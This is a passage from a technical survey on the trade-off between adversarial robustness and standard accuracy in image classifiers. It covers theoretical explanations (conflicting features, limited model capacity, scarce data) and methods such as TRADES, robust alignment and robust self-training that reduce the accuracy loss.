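When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that returns the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

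Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves the expected average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.9% | 0.1% |
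| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Tsipras's group calls the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. Standard training uses the weak features because any feature that correlates with the label improves accuracy. A classifier that resists the attack has to ignore them, which here lowers standard accuracy by 4.9 points.

The group proved that the conflict affects every possible classifier. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

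pδ / (1 − p),

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The 19% comes from counting mistakes. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 500 have a strong feature that points to the wrong label, while their weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features on at least 400 of those 500 inputs, or 80%. The attacker then reverses the weak features of the other 9,500 inputs, which makes them look exactly like the 500. The classifier still follows the weak features on at least 80% of these inputs, but those features now point to the wrong label, so it gets at most 1,900 right, or 19% of the total. It can't make up for this on the original 500, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong label.

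More data can't help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that uses the exact data distribution. The most accurate classifier combines both kinds of feature and reaches about 99.95% standard accuracy, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this mechanism in linear classifiers for MNIST. Standard training gave weight to features that correlated weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain correlation. A standard classifier trained on only the better-correlated features was robust, even though its training used no adversarial examples. Adding weaker features raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results are good evidence that the mechanism operates in a simple model, but they don't establish that deep networks lose accuracy on photographs for the same reason. The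 group also notes that with limited data, some of the weight on weak features may come from noise.

### Do the classes lie far enough apart?

In Tsipras's problem, the attacker can make an input look as if it came from the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) presents evidence that this doesn't happen in common image datasets. In the paper, data is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Four image datasets met this condition with r much larger than the ε that researchers normally use.

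*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* then proves that if the data source is r-separated, some classifier has no standard error and no robust error for changes smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker changes a cat photograph by less than r, the result is less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class. As a proof of concept, the paper describes neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets.

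These measurements cover only the images in each dataset, so they don't rule out a conflict. In high dimensions, sampled inputs can be far apart even when the distributions of their classes overlap. A sample from Tsipras's distribution, for example, would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, two inputs almost always differ by more than 5 in at least one of them, far more than 2ε = 0.12, yet the 19% bound still applies.

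Even if the classes really are separated, a robust classifier may not be learnable from the available data. Assigning each image to the nearest class requires knowing its distance to every possible cat photograph, but CIFAR-10 contains only 5,000 training images of cats. A new cat photograph may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any of those cats. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes a result by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues for algorithms that learn through statistical queries about the data. In one constructed problem, the number of queries needed to learn a robust classifier grows exponentially with the number of input values, while the number for a standard classifier grows only polynomially.

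Raghunathan and colleagues reject the conflict explanation for a simpler reason. If people can't see the attacker's changes, a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. People would then resemble the classifier with 95% on both measures, and standard networks would resemble the one with 99.9% standard accuracy. Human vision makes it likely that a good robust classifier exists, but it doesn't make it likely that such a classifier can match the best standard accuracy.

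### Too simple a model

A model can also lose accuracy because it can't represent the boundary that robustness requires. Suppose the whole population is three points on a plane, with dogs at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a cat at (0, 1). The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1.2. A horizontal line at height 0.5 classifies all three points correctly, but the attacker can move any of them across it.

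A linear classifier can resist the attack on at most two of the three points, and when it does, it gets the third wrong even without an attack. Its lowest possible robust error is therefore one in three, and reaching it raises standard error from zero to one in three. A more flexible classifier could answer "cat" whenever the horizontal coordinate is between −1.5 and 1.5, and would make no mistakes with or without an attack.

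Preetum Nakkiran argued in 2019 that simplicity, rather than robustness itself, causes the loss of accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give his result for linear classifiers on one constructed problem:

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0.

If γ were 0.5, for example, a standard error of 1% would imply a robust error of at least 90%. Tsipras's bound applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as another result about linear classifiers. A more flexible model would help in Nakkiran's problem but not in Tsipras's.

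The main objection to this explanation is that Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 100% of its training images correctly even under attack, according to Raghunathan and colleagues. The network is therefore flexible enough to solve the training problem, although this doesn't prove that it could represent a classifier that is robust on all photographs.

In Mądry's experiments, the smallest MNIST networks couldn't solve the training problem at all, and adversarial training reduced standard accuracy more in the narrow CIFAR-10 network than in the wide one. Limited network size therefore explains part of the rise in standard error, but the error still rises substantially in a network that fits its training data perfectly.

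### How far robustness has to move the boundary

Morris and colleagues studied models with no limits on their flexibility, which can divide the inputs between two labels in any way. They compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error, with a classifier that has the lowest possible robust error. "Geometric accuracy" in their title refers to how close the two classifiers' regions are to each other.

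They proved that, within any bounded area, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Dividing ε by four therefore divides the bound by four if the boundary is smooth and by two if it has corners.

Moving the decision boundary a short distance from the Bayes boundary adds little standard error, because the two labels are almost equally likely for the inputs whose predictions change. A shift of size t adds an error of order t². For small ε, the extra standard error is therefore of order ε² if the boundary is smooth and of order ε if it has corners. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard class, the best threshold moved by 0.26, but average standard error rose by only 0.3 points.

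The theorem's bound may be too loose to be useful for photographs. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so for perturbations of up to 8/255, the bound is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times another constant. Colour values range only from 0 to 1, so unless that other constant is very small, the bound doesn't meaningfully limit how far the boundary can move.

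The result also assumes that the density of each class varies continuously, but Tsipras's strong feature takes only two values. The two theorems therefore don't contradict each other.

Morris and colleagues also extended their result to finite datasets, but the proof requires a number of examples on the order of ε^(−Cd), where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ten input values and ε = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the number has thousands of digits. Training may require less data than the proof does, especially since real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. But the result illustrates how a model can be flexible enough and still have far too little data.

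### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding correctly labelled examples can increase standard error even when the model can represent a perfect robust solution. Their simplest case is a regression with three inputs, where the correct output is θ*·x for some true weights θ*.

Let θ* = (1, 0, ·), where the dot means that the third weight can be anything. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which reveals the third weight and nothing about the other two. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the method picks the smallest, so it sets the first two weights to zero. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, average zero, and have variances of 1 and 9 in the first two positions. The expected squared error is

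1 × (0 − 1)² + 9 × (0 − 0)² = 1.

Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The error becomes

1 × (0.5 − 1)² + 9 × (0.5 − 0)² = 2.5.

The extra example moved the first weight closer to its true value but moved the second away from its true value, and errors in the second weight matter nine times as much as errors in the first. If the true third weight is 1, both examples have the same correct answer, just as an image and its altered copy have the same label.

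Theorem 1 gives the general rule. Let v be the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly reveal, and w the part that remains unknown. Standard training misses v + w, while training with the extra examples misses only w. If Σ is the matrix of the inputs' variances and covariances, then

standard error before − standard error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term on the right measures the benefit of learning v and can't be negative, but the second term can. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the error rises by 1.5. Before the extra example was added, the missing parts v and w cancelled in the second position. Learning v alone removed one of them and left an error of 0.5 in that position.

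Three conditions are each enough to prevent an increase:

- Σ is the identity matrix, so errors in all directions matter equally. With variances of 1 and 1, the extra example would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and extra examples together determine every weight, so w is zero. Adding (1, −1, 0) as well would reveal both weights and lower the error to zero.
- There is a single extra example, and it is an eigenvector of Σ. Here, (1, 0, 0) would be safe because it changes only the first weight.

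The group also proved that standard error can increase by a large amount only if the true weights are sufficiently larger than those that standard training finds, that is, only if the correct solution is more complicated than the one that fits the original data.

The theorem assumes linear regression with a fitting rule that favors small weights. Training a neural network also selects one of many solutions that fit the training data, but not by this exact rule. The theorem therefore explains how standard error can rise, but it doesn't predict the size of the increase for an image classifier.

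### The staircase

An earlier example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows more directly how robustness can require a complicated solution. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct answer is the number itself, plus some noise. An attacker can change an input slightly, say from 2 to 2.1 or 1.9, but the correct answer stays at 2. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number.

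Standard training on a few examples finds a straight line. The line is slightly wrong at 1.9 and 2.1, but such inputs are rare, so its standard error is low. Adversarial training has to fit the flat steps as well. With only 40 examples, it learned a curve that fit the steps in the training data but predicted badly elsewhere. If the training data covered only 0 to 4 and the curve stayed flat after the last step, it would predict 4 for an input of 9, while the straight line would predict about 9.

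With 25,000 examples, the data included every step. Adversarial training then produced a lower error than standard training, because it learned the flat parts even where it had seen few inputs between the whole numbers. It had originally increased the error because there was too little data.

The training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Adding random variants of the training inputs, instead of the worst variants, also raised the error in small samples.

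When the group flattened the staircase, making the true function constant, adversarial training had lower standard error than standard training at every sample size. Requiring the same answer for neighbouring inputs now made the solution simpler and reduced the influence of noise. In a small sample, the requirement therefore helps if the robust solution is simpler than the one standard training would find, and hurts if it is more complicated.

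### When the loss of accuracy also reduces robustness

When data is scarce, adversarial training can raise standard error so much that robust error rises too. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for attacks that reduce the information about the correct class, such as masking part of an object.

In their model, one feature is +r/2 or −r/2 and always reveals the label. The remaining features are pure noise. Suppose the informative feature is +6 or −6, the other 9,999 have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move the informative feature by 4.5. With 50 training examples, their formula gives roughly:

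| Training | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 26% |
| Adversarial | 26% | 44% |

With so few examples, a classifier can also tell the two classes apart by chance differences in the noise. The attack shrinks the informative feature from 6 to 1.5 in the training data, so a classifier trained adversarially relies less on that feature and more on the noise. With 1,000 examples, the standard error after adversarial training falls below 2%.

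Clarysse and colleagues saw a similar pattern on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could place a black 2 × 2 mask on each image. Adversarial training led to a higher error rate under attack than standard training when there were few training images, and a lower one when there were many. The usual small ℓ∞ changes aren't concentrated on the object as the mask is, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary PGD training fails on small datasets.

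### Does more data close the gap?

If too little data is the cause, the gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by training a small wide residual network with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 4/255, using from 1,250 to all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images. The gap shrank as they added images, and they extrapolated that enough data would close it.

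The evidence is useful but limited. Most results are averages over only two runs, and none of the experiments used the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The extrapolation also assumes that the gap keeps shrinking beyond 50,000 images, but a gap that shrinks from 8 points to 4 could level off at 3. With only 100 images, the adversarially trained network was sometimes slightly more accurate than the standard one, which the staircase example doesn't explain.

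Tsipras and colleagues reported the opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. They suggest that when images are scarce, adversarial training acts like extra training data, because it teaches the network to ignore changes that shouldn't affect the label. With enough real images, in their account, the network loses more accuracy by ignoring non-robust features than it gains from this effect.

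On MNIST, both groups found that adversarial training lowers standard error when the dataset is small, but they disagree about large datasets. Raghunathan's group found that the benefit shrank as the dataset grew, until both training methods had the same low error, and that adversarial training never became worse. They attributed the disagreement to starting weights that had kept adversarial training from converging. The increase in standard error that Tsipras's group measured on MNIST therefore probably comes from incomplete training, which none of the three main explanations covers.

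Starting weights don't settle the disagreement on CIFAR-10. The gap may first grow and then shrink, with each group having seen a different part of the curve. We can test this idea in the model that Min and colleagues analysed. Each feature is μy plus normal noise, with μ > 0, and training gives it a weight between −1 and 1. On unaltered data, the best weight is 1.

Standard training gives each feature a weight of 1 or −1, matching the sign of its average evidence in the training data. Adversarial training should do the same only if that average is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise give the feature a weight of zero. The formula in the paper mistakenly gives a feature with too little evidence the full weight with the wrong sign, even though a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss.

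The table uses zero. It shows the average weight that training gives to a feature with μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the amount of training data increases, the gap between standard and adversarial training against the weak attacker (ε below μ) grows from 0.01 to 0.11 and then shrinks back to 0.01. Against the strong attacker (ε above μ), the gap grows steadily towards 1, because more data make it clearer that the feature isn't safe to use. The strong attacker's result is the conflict Tsipras describes, while the weak attacker's resembles the effect Raghunathan attributes to a shortage of data.

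Min and colleagues also describe a middle regime, in which adding data first lowers the loss of the adversarially trained classifier, then raises it, then lowers it again. With the corrected weights, this regime disappears from the linear model. Their simulations with a different loss showed a similar rise and fall, so the regime may exist in other settings. None of their experiments used images.

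A real image has many features of different strengths, so a single ε can be weak for some and strong for others. The extra standard error would then shrink with more data but not disappear. A larger ε would make more features unusable, which fits the steady rise in standard error with ε on CIFAR-10. Differences in ε, norm and network could explain why the two groups found opposite trends, but neither group tested this.

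The reconciliation is also incomplete because this model can't reproduce the early benefit that Tsipras and colleagues saw. In the model, adversarial training never gives a feature more weight on average than standard training does. The early benefit is more like the flat staircase, where the robust solution is also the simpler one.

Min and colleagues also found weak and strong regimes in a second model, where they counted mistakes directly. In an example with ten columns, each column has one point of each class, a short distance apart. Standard training makes no mistakes on these points, and neither does adversarial training if ε is smaller than that distance. If ε is larger, fitting a point robustly pushes the boundary past the column's other point. Adversarial training on one example then misclassifies 1 of the 20 points, and once the data include every column, it misclassifies 10.

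By this measure, the distances between classes reported in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* place image datasets in the weak regime, where more data should not raise standard error. But the same images could still be partly in the strong regime when judged by the strength of single features. The distance between classes is therefore not enough to predict whether the increase in standard error will disappear.

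### A loss that remains with infinite data

Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy even with infinite data and a model that can represent the best classifier. The model is a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. It receives labelled examples of a new task and an input to classify, and infers the task without changing its weights. The attacker alters only the input to be classified, within an ℓ2 limit.

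Suppose each class has a Gaussian distribution. Let μ be the vector of feature means and Σ the covariance matrix. The classifier with the lowest standard error uses the feature weights Σ⁻¹μ. The one with the lowest robust error uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with ε. Adding τ makes the classifier rely less on features with a small mean, even if they have very little noise.

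Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and one feature has mean 2y and standard deviation 1, while another has mean 0.5y and standard deviation 0.25. Without an attack, the two are equally reliable, since each mean is two standard deviations from zero. But an attacker who can move the input by 1.1 can reverse the sign of the second feature's mean.

| Classifier | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
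|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard error | 2 and 8 | 0.2% | 65% |
| Lowest robust error | 1 and 0.47 | 1.3% | 16% |

Both sets of weights come from the exact distribution, so more data would not change them. Kumano proved that, with enough layers, standard training leads the transformer to the weights in the top row and adversarial training leads it to those in the bottom row, up to a scaling factor that doesn't affect the answers. The loss of standard accuracy disappears only if there is no attack or if all the informative features have the same variance. Both classifiers then give the features the same relative weights.

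The proof supports the conflict explanation because the transformer can represent both classifiers and has unlimited data, so the rise in standard error can't come from a model that is too simple or from too few examples. However, the proof assumes that the classes overlap and that every feature follows a normal distribution, so it doesn't show whether photographs contain the same conflict.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention to distinguish pairs of image classes that they hadn't seen in training. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs. Results varied between runs by 3 to 6 points (one standard deviation), so the smaller drop is uncertain. These experiments used finite data, so they can't show that the drop in accuracy would persist with more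 data.

### Which explanation fits which case

The explanations don't exclude one another, and the best fit depends on the network, the dataset and ε:

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras's and Kumano's constructed problems | Conflict in the data | The loss remains with unlimited data and a suitable model |
| Mądry's smallest MNIST networks | Too simple a model | They couldn't fit the altered training images, but larger networks could |
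| Tsipras's loss on the full MNIST dataset | Incomplete training | It disappeared with different starting weights |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limits up to 4/255 | Mostly too little data | The network fits nearly all altered training images, and the gap shrinks as data are added |
| Small CIFAR-10 subsets with masked images | Too little data | With enough images, adversarial training helps |

The cause of the rise in standard error is hardest to identify on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mądry's wide network loses accuracy only on new images, which is consistent with a shortage of data. So is Raghunathan and colleagues' finding that extra unlabelled images reduce the drop in accuracy. But a conflict between accuracy and robustness would look similar in a finite dataset, because a large network can memorise the labels of 50,000 training images even if the patterns it needs to classify new ones aren't robust.

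Readers can partly check the cause on their own dataset. If accuracy on altered training images is low, the network may be too small or may not have finished training, so a larger network, a longer run or different starting weights may help. If that accuracy is close to 100%, the next step is to train standard and adversarially trained networks on a quarter, a half and all of the images, and compare the gap in standard error at each size. A gap that keeps shrinking suggests that more data will help. If it levels off well above zero, or grows, the cause may be that the network can't safely use some patterns at that ε.

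## Reducing the increase in standard error

The easiest way to lower a robust network's standard error is to give up some robustness, as Tsipras's group did by leaving half of each training batch unaltered. A method improves the trade-off itself only if it raises standard accuracy, robust accuracy, or both without lowering either, on the same network and under the same attack.

### Changing the loss

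Zhang and colleagues designed the TRADES loss around their split of robust error into standard error and boundary error. Neither has a useful slope for training, so both need smooth stand-ins. Cross-entropy serves for standard error. For boundary error, which counts the correct answers that some allowed change flips, take a classifier with two labels, whose score s(x) is positive for one label and negative for the other. A change δ flips the answer when s(x) and s(x + δ) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. Let φ be a decreasing function that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or less. Then

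boundary error ≤ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} φ( s(x) · s(x + δ) / λ ) ],

where λ is any positive number. The correct label doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The bound therefore also counts images near the boundary that the network already gets wrong, which can only make it larger.

With many labels, and with β = 1/λ, the training loss becomes

L(θ, x, y) + β max_{δ ∈ S} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The proof covers two labels, and the extension to more labels is a heuristic.

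The left-hand term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the right-hand term penalises answers that change under attack. β sets the balance. Suppose two networks give the correct one of two labels these probabilities:

| | Unaltered image | Worst altered image | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Network D | 70% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.49 |

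Training favours C at β = 1 because C is more confident on the unaltered image, and D at β = 6 because D's answer changes less when the image is altered. Mądry's loss depends only on the altered image, so it is 0.51 for both.

The attack used in training also differs from Mądry's. It searches for the change to the image that moves the probabilities furthest from p(x), whatever the correct label is. The divergence is at its minimum at the unaltered image, where the gradient is zero and PGD would make no progress, so Zhang's group first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

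They measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a limit of about 8/255:

| β | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds less than half a point for each point lost. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point and adds 4.6 points of robust accuracy.

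A very large β can ruin a classifier. Zhang's group gives an example in which the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has 0% standard error and 100% robust error, while one that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% standard error and 50% robust error. Training with a small β leads towards the first classifier, and with a large β towards the second.

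So β lets the user choose a point on the trade-off. It is less clear whether TRADES also improves the trade-off itself. In the original experiments, a wide residual network trained with TRADES at β = 1 reached 88.6% standard accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry's network. However, early stopping explains much of the advantage that TRADES first seemed to have.

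Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a WRN-28-10 three times each with PGD training and TRADES, and kept the best epoch of each run. PGD training had 87.5% standard accuracy and 51.0% under AutoAttack, and TRADES had 85.4% and 51.9%. TRADES lost 2.1 points of standard accuracy and gained only 0.9 under AutoAttack, which looks like a move along the trade-off. TRADES compared better with PGD training on a ResNet-18 in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), where it lost half a point of standard accuracy and gained 2.7 points under AutoAttack.

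*PRBench* also includes a hybrid called KL-PGD, which generates altered images with the TRADES attack but trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. It had 87.6% standard accuracy and 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.8% and 46.3% for PGD training. It used no extra data and took slightly less time to train. Someone who cares mostly about ordinary inputs might prefer it despite its lower robust accuracy.

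TRADES needs slightly more computation than PGD training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that one TRADES update with ten attack steps takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with about three for an ordinary update. By the same count, a ten-step PGD update takes 23.

### Treating images near the boundary differently

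PGD training uses the same ε for every image, although some images lie much closer to another class than others do. Requiring the full ε around an image near the boundary can move the boundary into the other class's region. Training may also move the boundary further from an image than ε requires, which can cause mistakes on new images without making the network more robust to perturbations within ε.

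Researchers disagree about how to reduce the increase in standard error. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) matches the size of the change to each image's distance from the decision boundary. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) tries to reduce excess margins. GAIRAT and MAIL take the opposite approach and give more weight to images near the boundary, on the grounds that these are the easiest to attack.

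Wang and colleagues compiled results for a PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. The top row is ordinary PGD training with weight averaging:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 83.5% | 49.9% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% |

MMA gains 2 points of standard accuracy but loses almost 13 points of robust accuracy. GAIRAT and MAIL do worse on both. HAT does better, though it still loses some robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it has 59.2% standard accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% for PGD training. Many of these figures come from the original papers, which used different settings, so only the large gaps are safe to interpret.

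Wang's group then tested how much images near the boundary matter, meaning training images that the network misclassifies after a change of only 0.8/255, a tenth of ε. Training on these images with changes much smaller than ε had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable size improved standard accuracy. Doing the same to the other images removed much of the robustness. If this holds more widely, full-strength attacks on images near the boundary lower standard accuracy and add little robustness.

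Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses a small, fixed change for these images and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty works as follows:

1. Make two ordinary variants of an image, for example by shifting one and flipping the other.
2. Attack each variant separately.
3. Blend the two attacked variants, say 30% of one and 70% of the other.
4. Blend the network's predictions on the two unattacked variants in the same proportions.
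5. Penalise the network if its prediction on the blended image differs from the blended prediction.

The idea behind it, called robust alignment, is that the values inside the network should change in proportion to changes in the image. Moving the image halfway towards an adversarial example should move those values halfway too, as long as the final answer stays the same. This is the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow's group blamed for adversarial examples, but here the slope has to stay small enough not to change the answer. The supporting theorem assumes a perfectly smooth network, which excludes networks with ReLUs, and a vanishingly small ε, which excludes attacks at 8/255.

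On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT raised standard accuracy by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 points over PGD training. With a WRN-28-10, standard accuracy was unchanged at 87.5% and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.8 points. On the ResNet-18, RAAT scored 0.3 and 0.2 points higher than Cons-AT, the strongest competing method, but these differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a recent method that already includes weight averaging, raised standard accuracy by 0.7 points to 82.8% and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points to 51.7%.

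These gains are real but small. *VanillaBench* gives the standard accuracy of an ordinary WRN-28-10 as 96.0%, so RAAT still lowers standard accuracy by 8.5 points, as much as PGD training does in this comparison.

Wang's group also ranks methods by the average of standard and AutoAttack accuracy, which can mislead. A PreActResNet-18 with no defence has 72.9% standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it would score about 36.5 even if every attack succeeded. That is higher than the scores of two defences on the same dataset, GAIRAT (35.9) and MAIL (31.6).

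### Adding unlabelled images

Changing the loss doesn't give the network any new information about how images vary, and a shortage of data is one likely cause of the extra standard error. Labelled images are expensive, but unlabelled ones are often plentiful. Robust self-training uses them in three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Let it label the unlabelled images. Its answers are called pseudo-labels, and some of them will be wrong.
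3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together, with a loss that covers the unaltered and the altered version of every image.

Yair Carmon and colleagues, among others, proposed robust self-training in 2019 to improve robustness. Raghunathan and colleagues studied its effect on standard error. The pseudo-labels bring the robust network's answers closer to the standard network's across the whole range of likely inputs, not only at the training images. In Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase example, the straight line learned by standard training gives a pseudo-label of about 9 for an input of 9, so robust self-training learns a flat step there at about the right height.

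They proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. Call the standard solution θ_std. Robust self-training picks the weights θ that minimise

(θ − θ_std)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_std),

subject to two conditions: θ must fit the labelled examples exactly, and its answer must not change under any allowed change to any input. The unlabelled data supply Σ, the inputs' covariance matrix. Theorem 2 states that the standard error of the result is never higher than that of θ_std, and that its robust error equals its standard error.

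In their three-weight regression, where the first two true weights are 1 and 0, the extra example raised the error from 1 to 2.5 because training picked the smallest weights that add up to 1. Robust self-training must also find weights that add up to 1, but it picks those closest to the standard solution, 0 and 0, when distances in the second direction count nine times as much. These are 0.9 and 0.1, and the error is

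1 × (0.9 − 1)² + 9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.1.

The result can't have a higher error than θ_std because the true weights also satisfy the conditions. Moving from θ_std to the nearest point that satisfies them, in the same measure of distance that defines the error, never increases the distance to the true weights.

The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data, a linear truth and attacks that never change the correct answer. For photographs the evidence is experimental. Raghunathan's group used 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, and trained WRN-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

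| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 0 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 0 | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding robust self-training to PGD raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points. The gain in robustness is probably overstated, because the PGD baseline uses Mądry's original figures. Rice's group later reached 57.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack with ordinary PGD training and no extra data, just by keeping the best epoch. Early stopping doesn't explain the rise in standard accuracy, though, since their early-stopped wide network had a standard accuracy of 86.1% on CIFAR-10.

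The extra images also help standard training. Standard self-training on the same images reached 96.4% accuracy, so a fair comparison puts the remaining increase in standard error at 4.6 percentage points, down from 7.9. The relative improvement is smaller. The robust network still makes 2.3 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the standard one, compared with 2.6 times before.

The pseudo-labels matter as much as the images. Another method used the same 500,000 images without pseudo-labels and only penalised the network for changing its prediction under attack. It had 56.5% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of PGD training with no extra images.

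At limits smaller than 8/255, robust self-training had a lower standard error than standard training on the labelled images alone, regardless of how many images were labelled. The improvement over PGD training was about three times as large when labels were scarce. Training against rotations and shifts doesn't raise standard error, but robust self-training still added 0.8 points of standard accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy.

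### Generated images and larger networks

Half a million suitable photographs may not exist for a specialised task. A diffusion model, which makes images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, can generate as many as needed. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million generated images to train a network with 267 million weights, which reached 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

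Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They carried out 238 training runs with networks of 6 million to 316 million weights and up to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, which they measured by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run:

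loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

According to the fitted law, the 2023 network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, the group trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and this smaller network reached 93.1% standard accuracy and 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The group's largest network, trained on 500 million examples drawn mostly from 300 million different generated images, reached 93.7% and 73.7%. Another, trained only on generated images, reached 93.3% and 71.7%.

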